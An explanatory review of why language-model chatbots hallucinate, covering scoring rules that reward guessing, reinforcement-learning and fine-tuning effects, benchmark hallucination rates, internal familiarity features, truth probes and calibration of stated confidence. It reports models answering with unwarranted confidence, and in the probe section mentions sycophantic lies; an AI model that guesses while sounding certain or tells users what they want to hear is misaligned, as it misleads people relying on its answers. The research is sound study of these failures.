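| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

With no penalty, the score is the accuracy. With a penalty of 1, the score is the accuracy minus the error rate, so the difference between the first two columns is the error rate. The check cut the error rate from about 28% to 9% for Gemini, 44% to 14% for GPT-5, 47% to 15% for Grok and 30% to 20% for Claude. It also lowered each model's accuracy by between 3 and 13 points, because some of the answers it discarded were right. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore reject the check for all four models.

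When the prompt stated the scoring rules, the check improved every score in the table. The experiment's design partly explains the improvement in the no-penalty column. The instructions there tell the model never to abstain, so the experimenters replaced the check with a prompt to pick the better of the two answers. Still, the result means a developer could build one system that guesses when a test rewards guessing and abstains when a test penalizes errors, without losing points on either kind of test.

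Telling the models how they would be scored also helped without any check. With a penalty of 1, Grok's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. Claude had declined about a third of the questions in the ordinary setting, and its accuracy rose by nine points when it was told to guess.

Even with the instructions, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 without the check, so a program that answered "I don't know" to everything would have scored higher. Kalai and colleagues also concede that users rarely specify how sure they want an answer to be, so even a model that adjusts well to a stated penalty needs a sensible default for ordinary conversation.

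### Test scores and training rewards

One objection to this explanation is that a benchmark score is not a training reward. Developers run benchmarks to measure a model, and the training software does not use the results to adjust the model's parameters. A company could penalize its chatbot's errors heavily in training and then publish its plain accuracy. If that chatbot guessed, the scoring of public tests would not explain why.

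Kalai and colleagues reply that during development, a company compares many versions of a model with different data, architectures and training methods, and keeps the ones that score best. This selection favours guessing even if no reward does so directly. Artificial Analysis (2025), an independent testing company, made a similar point when it launched a test that penalises errors. It said that scoring without penalties gives developers a reason to train models to attempt every question.

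The pressure is plausible, since few companies would want to announce a new model whose accuracy was ten points lower, as Gemini's was with the check. But the SimpleQA experiment involved no training, and Kalai and colleagues document no case of a company dropping a remedy because it lowered benchmark scores. Three of the four work or have worked at OpenAI, so they may have seen such decisions, but their evidence for this step is indirect.

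The objection is much weaker for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, where the model's score is its reward. If developers give no credit for abstaining, they train the model directly with the kind of scoring that Kalai and colleagues criticise.

The formula for reinforcement learning illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose a model is right a quarter of the time on questions of some kind, cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and at first guesses on half of these questions and declines to answer the rest. Suppose also that $\beta$, the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model, is 0.5. If only correct answers earn a point, a guess earns 0.25 points on average, and the share of questions on which the model guesses rises to 62%. If an error also loses a point, a guess averages −0.5 points and the share falls to 27%. A weaker penalty for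 drifting would make both changes larger.

### Training models to reason

Companies have used this kind of reinforcement learning since 2024 to produce reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. Song, Shi and Zhao measured a side effect in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025). They trained models on mathematics problems and tested them on problems with too little information to solve. Standard training could reduce the rate at which models declined to answer by more than 80%. Making 10% of the training problems unanswerable restored much of the lost ability to decline, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems.

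The models declined fewer of the impossible problems after reinforcement learning than before it. This is the strongest evidence that rewards can cause guessing rather than merely fail to remove it. The narrow next-token account can't explain why guessing increased at this stage. The experiment used small models and mathematics problems, so it does not show how much of a commercial chatbot's guessing about people or books comes from rewards.

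OpenAI's early reasoning models showed a similar rise on questions about people. In the April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini, the hallucination rate on PersonQA, a test about public figures, was 16% for the earlier o1, 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini. OpenAI noted that o3 made more claims overall, and therefore more correct ones as well as more false ones. The higher rate for o4-mini may also reflect its size, since smaller models retain fewer facts. These comparisons are weaker evidence than a controlled experiment because the three models differ in more than their amount of reinforcement learning.

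The rise did not last. GPT-5-mini, which also reasons before it answers, made about a quarter as many errors on SimpleQA as o4-mini. Reasoning helps with letter counts, but the reward determines what the model does when reasoning doesn't produce an answer. Developers can change that reward by penalising errors, giving credit for abstaining, or rewarding accurate statements of confidence.

### Example answers that the model had no way to know

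Training on example dialogues, which comes before reinforcement learning, can also encourage guessing. Suppose someone hired to write example answers looks up the schoolteacher's birthday and includes it. The answer is true, but the base model has no information about the birthday, so the example pairs a question the model can't answer with a confidently stated date. Training on many examples like this could teach the model to supply a date whenever a user asks for one.

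Gekhman and colleagues tested this idea in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They asked a version of Google's PaLM 2 a large set of factual questions, repeating each one many times, and sorted the facts by how reliably the model answered correctly. Then they fine-tuned the model on question sets of equal size that contained different proportions of facts it had never got right.

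The model learned the unknown facts more slowly than the others, so they did little damage early in training. Its accuracy on other questions fell roughly in proportion to the number of unknown facts it had learned. Stopping training early avoided most of this drop, as did removing the unknown facts from the training set, even though they were all true.

False statements may survive later training partly because fine-tuning teaches a model how to respond to unfamiliar questions. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang et al., 2024) found that when a model is asked an unfamiliar question, its answer tends to resemble the answers given to unfamiliar questions in its fine-tuning data. If those answers were specific facts, the model invents a specific fact. When the researchers changed those answers to "I don't know", the model tended to say that instead.

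When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their small models on biographies of new invented people, the models quickly lost facts about the people they had learned about before. This is more like damage to memory than a bad policy. Both effects may occur together, but they need different remedies. Changing the target answers would correct a bad policy, while preserving old facts may require mixing old material into the new training data.

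Meta applied the first remedy to Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how the team generated questions from the training text, had the model answer each one several times, and trained it to decline those it consistently got wrong. Unlike the abstentions in ordinary text, the "I don't know" responses in these examples are matched to questions this particular model can't answer.

Fine-tuning on new facts does not fit either version of the next-token account neatly. The model still learns from the example dialogues by next-token prediction, but the harm comes from examples that do not match what the base model has learned. The same loss would teach it to abstain from answering if the examples were better chosen.

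### How often current models guess

Current chatbots differ widely in how often they guess, which offers another test of the narrow account. The most useful figures come from a benchmark of factual recall and abstention introduced in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a paper by Jackson, Keating and colleagues at Artificial Analysis. The current version has 3,000 questions on business, law, health, the humanities, science and software, which models answer without search or other tools.

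The company calculates the hallucination rate by dividing the number of wrong answers by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20, its hallucination rate is 50%, even though only 20% of its responses are false. The rate therefore measures how often a model answers wrongly when it lacks the right answer, rather than how often users will meet a false statement.

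Leading models differ widely in how often they guess instead of declining when they don't have the right answer. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon guessed in 4% of such cases and Gemini 4 Carbon in 11%. In October and November 2026, Artificial Analysis also reported rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

A model with a high hallucination rate can still answer many questions correctly. The test's net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and it was 54 for Carbon and 48 for Opus 5.5. Together with the hallucination rates, these scores imply that Carbon answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly, while Opus 5.5 answered about 65% correctly and 17% wrongly. Carbon therefore ranks higher when each wrong answer cancels out a correct one, although Opus 5.5 gave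 more correct answers.

A low rate does not require much knowledge, since a program that declined every question would score 0%. In another listing by Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

The definition also matters when companies publish their own figures. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, a hallucination rate of 51% in September. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave a rate of 4.2% in its launch post for the same model, then changed it later that day. The 51% and 4.2% figures are so far apart that they almost certainly measure different things.

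The four autumn figures come from different test conditions. Artificial Analysis ran the two Gemini models at high effort and the other two at maximum effort, where effort is how much reasoning a model does before it answers. More reasoning could help a model detect that it lacks an answer, or help it construct a plausible one. Companies also define their own effort levels, so "high" at Google may not mean less reasoning than "maximum" elsewhere. These settings may account for some of the gap between 11% and 50%.

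Comparisons within one company avoid part of this problem. At maximum effort, OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a rate of 92%, while GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51% and its accuracy was four points higher. These figures come from the version of the test used before October 2026. The later version dropped questions that had become too easy, so GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 59% on that version does not show that OpenAI's models have become worse again.

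The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro was more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but both had a hallucination rate of 88%. More knowledge had not made the model more likely to abstain when it lacked the right answer. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that the hallucination rate fell by 38 percentage points in Gemini 3.1 Pro. In Artificial Analysis's tests, the new model got about as many questions right as Gemini 3 Pro (55% compared with 56%) but guessed on far fewer of the rest.

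All these models were first trained on next-token prediction. If that training alone determined how often a chatbot guesses, models should guess at broadly similar rates when they lack an answer. Differences in training data and model size could cause some variation, and the questions a more knowledgeable model can't answer are harder. Neither explanation fits Gemini 3.1 Pro well, because its accuracy barely changed. The most likely cause is a change in post-training, although this is an inference from the scores.

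The spread in the Artificial Analysis figures shows that guessing is not an inevitable result of pretraining, but it does not show why the high-rate models guess. Their post-training may have rewarded guessing, as in the experiment by Song and colleagues, or it may have left the base model's habit mostly unchanged. Testing the same model after each stage of training would distinguish these possibilities, but the figures cover only finished assistants.

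In their argument about model selection, Kalai and colleagues worried that specialised hallucination tests rarely reach the main leaderboards. The current version of Artificial Analysis' headline index, described in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, gives 10% of the weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to a low hallucination rate. If a model answers half the questions correctly and a quarter wrongly, and declines the rest, one more guess raises its expected score on the index only if the guess is more than two-thirds likely to be right.

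Other parts of the index still reward guessing. HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 expert-level questions with another 10% of the weight, counts only correct answers. The company's legal test, which is outside the index, is stricter about errors and gives no credit for a task if the judges find even one material hallucination. If scores shape models as strongly as Kalai and colleagues believe, models should guess less as developers compete on tests that penalize errors, even where the models' knowledge stays the same.

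## Does a model know when it does not know?

To guess less without losing correct answers, a model has to decline the questions it would get wrong and answer the rest. Something in the model must therefore differ when it is asked for Einstein's birthday, which it has learned, and for the schoolteacher's, which it hasn't. It is not obvious why a model that just produced likely text would have such a signal. Researchers have looked for one in models' answers and in their internal activity. In this section, saying that a model "knows" it lacks an answer means only that some measurable quantity predicts whether it will be right.

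### Asking a model to mark its own answers

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic ran an early test in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They had a model answer a question, then showed it the question and its answer and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. They took the probability the model gave to "A" as its estimate of the chance that the answer was right. These were base models with up to 52 billion parameters, so post-training can't account for the results.

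Without worked examples in the prompt, the estimates were poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50%. With 20 examples they were reasonably well calibrated, and answers rated above 50% were right far more often than answers in general. This advantage grew with model size. Showing the model five of its own attempts before asking about one of them also helped. The same models did badly when a multiple-choice question offered "none of the above", an option that even the largest model chose too rarely.

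Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. For each training question, they collected 30 answers and used the share that were correct as the target. The table gives the AUROC of the largest model's predictions, which is the chance that a random question it usually got right gets a higher score than a random question it usually got wrong. AUROC is 1 for a perfect predictor and 0.5 for random guessing.

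| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and code |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Story completion | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| School maths problems (in neither training set) | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The models' ability to predict whether they would answer correctly carried over from trivia to other tasks, but unevenly, and on new tasks the predicted probabilities were often much too low. The models may also have simply learned which questions are hard for everyone. To check this, the researchers compared two models of similar ability trained on different text. Each was slightly better at predicting its own successes than the other's. This suggests that the predictions partly reflect what the particular model knows, though much of the signal may come from the difficulty of the question.

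### Disagreement among samples

The consistency check that Kalai and colleagues ran on SimpleQA compares two answers to the same question. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, had already developed a finer version. They draw ten answers and put two of them in the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. Another language model can judge whether they do. Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers spread over the groups. In its simplest form it is

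$$SE=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of answers in group $i$. If all ten answers agree, the result is 0. A split of seven and three gives 0.61, and ten different birthdays give 2.30.

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy identified wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79. The true-or-false question reached 0.70, and entropy computed from the exact wording reached only 0.69, because it counts rephrasings as disagreements. Semantic entropy sometimes groups answers incorrectly. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave the year and others the full date, so the method flagged a correct answer as invented.

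The narrow next-token account can explain this success, since a calibrated base model asked repeatedly for the schoolteacher's birthday will give different dates. The spread of probability across those dates is evidence that the model doesn't know the answer, but a single reply shows only one date. This explanation doesn't require the model to have a separate record of what it has learned.

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. It can't detect a mistake that a model makes every time, such as a misconception from its training text. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) found that, across several datasets, all the samples agreed in meaning on 39% to 99% of the questions that produced hallucinations. Semantic entropy is zero in those cases. The probabilities of individual tokens still tended to show more uncertainty for false answers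 than for correct ones, but with a lot of overlap.

Semantic entropy also does poorly at identifying questions that have no answer. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. Semantic entropy separated the two with an average AUROC of about 0.53, close to chance. One likely reason is that a model can invent the same answer every time, or decline every time, and both count as agreement.

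Other researchers have reduced the number of answers that must be sampled. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) reached the same performance with 41% fewer samples on average. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) removed the need for repeated samples by training a simple classifier to estimate semantic entropy from the model's internal state. The classifier did less well than methods that use ten times as much computation, but it worked well enough to show that the model's internal state during a single run contains some information about how much its answers would disagree.

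### Features that respond to familiar names

A language model computes a hidden state for each token, a long list of numbers that each layer updates. To interpret these numbers, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Many of these patterns, called features, are active only when the text concerns a particular subject.

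In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues searched for features that track whether a model knows about something. They tested two small open models from Google, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, on basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Some features in the middle layers were active almost only for known names, and others almost only for unknown names, across all four categories. One responded to "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had similar features.

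Although the features came from the base model, they affected how often the chat version declined to answer. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-name feature in the 2B chat model, it declined nearly all of 100 questions about unfamiliar names. Strengthening the known-name feature had the opposite effect. For example, the model had declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist, but it made up an answer after they strengthened this feature. The features also changed how much later parts of the network drew on the name when retrieving facts. The effects on declining were weaker in the 9B model and in Llama.

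Ferrando and colleagues concluded that chat training had reused a distinction the base model already made between familiar and unfamiliar names. Next-token training encourages this distinction. To keep its loss low, a model has to put high probability on the correct date for Einstein's birthday and spread probability over many dates for the schoolteacher's, which requires treating the two names differently.

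### Declining by default

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, by following how features strengthen or weaken one another before the first word of a reply. They tested the name Michael Batkin, which the model does not recognise. Haiku completed the fragment "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". When a user asked in a chat which sport he plays, it apologised and said that it could find no record of him.

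In the chat, the dialogue format activates a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the question is. The parts of Batkin's name activate "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features. The word "sport" activates features that make naming a sport more likely, but the "can't answer" features outweigh them, and the reply begins with an apology.

The process starts the same way for Michael Jordan, but his name also activates features specific to him. These features activate "known answer" features, which suppress both the "unknown name" and the "can't answer" groups, so nothing blocks the features that favour "Basketball".

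To test this account, the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features while Haiku processed the question about Batkin. The "can't answer" features weakened, and the model named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed the "known answer" features for the question about Jordan, the model sometimes replied with words like "Underspecified".

The researchers also found a hallucination that occurred without their intervening in the model. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. It replied that it could not confidently name a paper by Josh Batson, who is less famous. Karpathy's name had weakly activated some of the "known answer" features. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model also declined to name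 a paper by Karpathy.

This may explain some of the invented references that Kalai and Vempala's theorem does not. The check responds to the author's name, but the user wants a title, and a model may have seen a name thousands of times without retaining what the person wrote. A single case can't show how many invented references arise this way.

### How much do these features do?

The interventions were very strong. Ferrando and colleagues added a pattern about twice as large as the hidden state. The Anthropic researchers also had to raise features well above their usual levels, and strengthening the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Haiku decline the question about Jordan. Interventions this strong might make a model decline through a mechanism it does not normally use.

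In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) tested this possibility on the features that Ferrando and colleagues had found in Gemma 2 2B. They reproduced the original result. With strong steering, the model declined to answer 79% of unfamiliar questions, up from 33%. But when they set the unknown-name feature to a high value within its natural range, the share of questions it declined rose by only 1.5 percentage points, too little to distinguish from no effect.

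They also used questions that name the same thing in two ways, such as the video game "Battlefield Play4Free" and its abbreviation "BFP4F". The model's accuracy was 11 percentage points higher when the questions used the common name. Copying the whole hidden state from the common-name question into the rare-name question recovered nearly all of this gain, but copying only the known-name feature recovered none. The information is therefore present at that point in the network, but not in this feature.

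Che and Li then tried a broader pattern, the average difference between hidden states for known and unknown names. In Llama 3.1 8B, giving a known name the value of an unknown one reproduced 89% of the usual difference in how often the model declined to answer. Giving an unknown name the value of a known one removed only 7% of that difference, perhaps because other parts of the network hold the same information. In Gemma, the second change had the larger effect, at 61% compared with 27% for the first. These models do have a signal of familiarity, but describing it as a single switch is too simple.

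Other work from 2026 extends the finding to more models. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering can suppress abstention in Bielik, a Polish model, as easily as it can induce it. Nguyen and colleagues studied ten models from five families, comparing each model's score for the most likely first word of an answer with its score for the most likely first word of an "I don't know". The difference separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.81, but the models still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions.

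Nguyen and colleagues traced this to the order in which the network's components act. Those that promote answering mostly act in earlier layers, while those that promote declining act later and are often too weak to reverse the outcome. A small classifier that read these components was right about whether to answer 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the models themselves. The models therefore contained usable information that their replies did not reflect.

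This order is nearly the reverse of the one in Haiku, where declining is the default and familiarity overrides it. The two studies used different models, and their questions also differed. The Haiku study used an ordinary question with an unfamiliar name, Batkin, whereas Nguyen and colleagues used questions that nobody could answer from the information given. Chatbots may not all decline by the same mechanism.

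A model may also decline in response to the wrong cue. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, gave 784 questions to Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba. The model declined 147, all about events after its training data ended. Nearly all the questions about that later period mentioned a year. The model declined none of 153 obscure questions about earlier events, such as who won the Oscar for best actor at the 1968 ceremony, and got about two-thirds of them wrong. It seems to have learned to decline questions that mention recent dates, but a recent date is only loosely related to whether it knows the answer.

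Kazei also tested whether the hidden state adds anything to the wording of the question, a comparison that many earlier studies left out. A classifier that read the hidden state before the first word of the reply predicted whether Qwen, a small model, would decline or give a wrong answer. It was 7 percentage points more accurate than the best classifier that used only the question and its category. For Gemma 2 2B, the margin was 16 points. The hidden state helped less in predicting whether Qwen's answer would be correct, where the margin was 3 points or less.

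### Wrong answers with high certainty

All the methods so far look for signs of uncertainty, so they would miss an error that came with none. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for such errors by selecting questions that a model got right in six attempts out of six, then asking them again after a short introduction. In the introduction, either a child asks for help with a school project or two students, Alice and Bob, are taking a test.

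The introductions made the models get some of these questions wrong. Simhi and colleagues measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and the second most likely token's, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still counted as certain. These percentages cover only errors on questions the model could otherwise answer, so they don't show what share of all hallucinations are made with certainty.

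For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions, the high-certainty errors from the two introductions overlapped by 27%, against about 4% for random selections of errors, so they were not random noise. Chat models were also more certain when wrong. In the child version, about a fifth of the base model Mistral 7B's errors had a probability of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of the chat model's errors had a probability of at least 0.9. This agrees with OpenAI's observation that GPT-4 became less calibrated after reinforcement learning.

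Next-token prediction could explain the high-certainty errors in the student version. Its introduction describes a hard test on which most people get at most three out of four answers right, and where guessing is better than leaving a blank. A wrong answer from Bob is a fairly natural continuation, so a high probability could reflect certainty about what Bob would write, even if the model would give the correct answer elsewhere. But high-certainty errors also followed the child's request for help, which contains no such hint.

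### Probes for truth

A more ambitious approach is to look for a signal of truth itself. Researchers give a model many true and false statements, record its hidden states, and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the true statements from the false ones. If the same probe worked on every kind of statement, that would show that the model represents truth in general, and developers could use the probe as a lie detector.

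Probes often work almost perfectly on statements like those they were trained on and fail elsewhere. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple sentences without the word "not" and then tested them on negated ones. In some early layers, the probes labeled almost all the true negated sentences false and almost all the false ones true. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both kinds of sentence. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes trained on different tasks mostly relied on unrelated patterns in the hidden state and rarely worked on each other's tasks.

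Probes carry over to new kinds of statement better in more capable models. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes for Llama 2 7B failed to carry over to negated statements on any of six topics, whereas probes for the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B succeeded on all six. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that even in a large model, Llama 3.3 70B, probes that scored above 0.95 on the kind of statement they were trained on missed sycophantic lies. Probes trained on every kind of statement did well on all of them. Probes trained on other kinds of statement carried over to sycophantic lies better in base models than in chat models, which suggests that post-training changed how the models represent such lies.

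A probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's hidden states, can fail even when those states contain the information it was meant to detect. If the true answer is always the one the model was supposed to give in the probe's training examples, the probe may learn to detect the expected answer instead. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows that such a probe can fail in a new situation while another simple classifier can still recover the truth from the same hidden states. Only test cases in which the true and expected answers differ can show which one a probe has learned to detect.

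### A learned check that can misfire

The narrow next-token account explains more of this evidence than one might expect. It predicts that sampled answers about unknown facts will disagree, and it explains why base models would distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones. But it gives no reason to expect a base model to say "I don't know" when a name is unfamiliar, and Haiku did not do so when it continued the fragment about Batkin. Post-training connects the signal that a name is unfamiliar, which the base model already has, to that response.

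Once that connection exists, likely text no longer fully explains a fabricated answer. In ordinary writing, requests for a paper by Karpathy and for one by Batson would both lead to a title. Haiku supplied a title for Karpathy and declined for Batson, because a check in the model counted Karpathy's name as a sign that the model had the answer. The training objective allows a network to develop such a check, but nobody could deduce from the objective how the check works or when it will fail. The wide form of the account can include the check under "later training", but the fabricated answer is then explained by the check rather than by likely text.

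This explanation applies only to some hallucinations. A base model has no link between unfamiliarity and declining to answer. The models that Simhi and colleagues tested could produce the right answer, so an unfamiliar name was not the problem. The evidence about models' internal workings also comes from systems that are older or much smaller than the leading chatbots of 2026.

If a faulty check causes the error, training the check better should help. Kazei's comparison offers weak evidence for this. Meta trained Llama 3 to abstain when it does not know the answer, and Kazei found no equivalent training in the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma. In Llama 3.2 3B, the hidden state predicted correct answers 21 to 25 percentage points better than the question alone did, more than twice Qwen's margin on the same questions. The models differ in many other ways, so testing one model before and after abstention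 training would be more conclusive.

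## Why do chatbots sound sure of themselves?

A chatbot's hidden state may help predict its mistakes, but users see only its words. When DeepSeek expanded "PGGB" as "Perfect Guard Group Buy", nothing in the reply marked it as a guess. Calling the model "overconfident" could mean several things.

### Probability, stated confidence and tone

Researchers can measure the probability a model gives its answer, either from the token probabilities or by sampling many answers and counting how often each one appears. They can also ask the model how sure it is and record the number it states, such as "90%". Or they can look at the tone of the prose. Most sentences contain neither what linguists call a hedge, which weakens a claim ("it may be"), nor a booster, which strengthens one ("I'm certain").

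A model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and still sound far too sure. Suppose that 98% of the sentences in the training text that give a birthday state it flatly, and 2% add "probably". A calibrated base model writing about the retired schoolteacher's birthday will spread its probability evenly over 365 dates and leave out "probably" 98% of the time. Its token probabilities match the text, but the reader will usually get a flat statement that is almost certainly false.

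When a chatbot states how confident it is, that statement is also predicted text. People often write that they are 90% or 100% sure and seldom that they are 12% sure, and the numbers they give depend on what they knew. Next-token training favors stating the model's own chance of being right only where that helps to predict what somebody else wrote. Aboulalaâ writes that high probability means "typical, not correct", and this is also true of the tokens in "90%".

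By contrast, *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that GPT-4's stated probabilities were substantially better calibrated than its token probabilities, even after the researchers rescaled the token probabilities to correct for overconfidence.

### How preference training changes the probabilities

The best-known evidence on token probabilities comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which found that post-training made GPT-4 less well calibrated on multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU collection, meaning that its probabilities became less reliable. The same post-training, though, made it much better at TruthfulQA, a set of questions with popular wrong answers.

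Multiple-choice letters are an easy case because the whole answer is one token. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested models on open-ended questions. They drew 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean "Paris", the confidence is 70%. They ran more than 650 tests on models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, even those with less than a billion parameters.

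Their explanation extends Kalai and colleagues' argument about $\delta$, that training should remove any miscalibration that an easily learned adjustment would fix. To adjust its confidence in an answer that can be worded in many ways, the model must be able to estimate, before it writes the first word, how its own answers would be distributed. This is feasible when the answer is a capital city but much harder when the model works through a maths problem step by step, and calibration broke down in that case. When the base models worked through school maths problems this way, they became underconfident, because their most common answer was almost always right even though many of the samples gave a different one.

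The argument depends on the next-token loss, so it gives no reason to expect calibration after other kinds of training. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The base model and a version trained on example dialogues were both trained with the next-token loss, and both were fairly well calibrated. The third version was much worse calibrated. It had also been trained with direct preference optimization, which trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. This comparison locates the drop in calibration more precisely than OpenAI's test does, but it covers only one family of models.

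Researchers usually summarise such results as a calibration error. They group answers by confidence, measure the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps. A model that is 90% confident in every answer and right 60% of the time has an error of 0.30. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), a preference-trained model had an error of 0.195, and further training aimed at calibration cut it to 0.024. When the researchers trained for calibration alone, the error fell almost to zero because the model guessed at random among four options, and its confidence matched its 25% accuracy.

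Commercial models' raw confidence scores can be heavily skewed toward 1.0. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports that GPT-4o mini had a raw confidence score of 1.0 on 45.7% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o on 22.7%. After rescaling, GPT-4o's calibration error was at most 4.8% on every benchmark tested, so the raw scores still contained usable information.

Users don't see a model's probabilities directly. If those probabilities have become too extreme, the model will give the same answer more consistently when asked again, but the wording of a single answer need not change.

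### What training text teaches about tone

The next-token explanation is that chatbots sound sure of themselves because they learn from text such as encyclopedias, textbooks and news reports, which mostly assert things. Someone who doesn't know a schoolteacher's birthday is unlikely to write a page giving it, so most sentences that give such dates were written by people who had a source. A model trained on those sentences learns to write in the same manner, but it doesn't have the source.

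Other kinds of text are far less assertive. People on forums often write "I think" and "not sure, but". Scientists routinely hedge in their papers to be precise and to anticipate objections, as *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) notes in its review of work by the linguist Hyland. The paper adds that confident wording does not by itself show that a claim is overstated. For example, "Paris is the capital of France" needs no hedge.

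If next-token training determines how sure a model sounds, a base model should sound sure when it continues an encyclopedia entry and unsure when it continues a forum thread. Studies of style give this some indirect support. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) compared model passages with comparable human passages on several dimensions of style, using the usual difference between two consecutive human passages as a baseline. According to *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), which summarises the results, base models generally matched the style of each genre better than models trained to follow instructions. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) describes a similar result from a study of 66 grammatical and rhetorical features, in which base versions of Llama imitated human text better than the tuned versions.

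*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) also found that newer instruction-tuned models wrote in a narrower style than people or earlier base models. Because the base models were also older, comparing them with the tuned models can't isolate the effect of tuning. All these studies measure style in general, and a model could match the grammar of a forum post while hedging less often than the post's author would.

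In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) studied language models' use of hedges and boosters. In 2023 they put 284 MMLU questions to nine models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, using 49 different prompts. When the prompt contained only the question, 5% of answers included any expression of certainty or uncertainty. When the models were asked to indicate how sure they were, about 65% of answers included one. Across all the prompts used to elicit such expressions or step-by-step reasoning, 20% of answers had boosters and 14% had hedges.

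Answers with boosters such as "I'm confident" were right 53% of the time, compared with 32% for answers with hedges and the 25% expected from random guessing. Confident wording was therefore some guide to accuracy, but a reader who trusted it would have been misled almost half the time.

Zhou and colleagues then gave the same prompts to earlier stages of the models. The base versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 used more hedges than boosters, as did a version of GPT-3 with only supervised fine-tuning. The versions trained with human feedback used more boosters. This counts against the narrow next-token account, under which the base model should already prefer boosters. Most of the prompts asked for an expression of certainty, so the results are little evidence of how often a base model would hedge without being asked.

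The narrow account explains plain statements better. Most factual sentences in print contain no hedge or booster, and neither do most chatbot answers, including the wrong ones.

This has not changed much. *Wrong with Confidence* (November 2026) found that models hedged only 24.7% of their wrong answers, though just 2.1% of the wrong answers were openly assertive. They hedged 11.1% of their right answers. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40% of the time. Using tone to tell right answers from wrong ones gave an AUROC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. The internal measures of uncertainty in the previous section mostly did considerably better, though they were tested on different questions and models.

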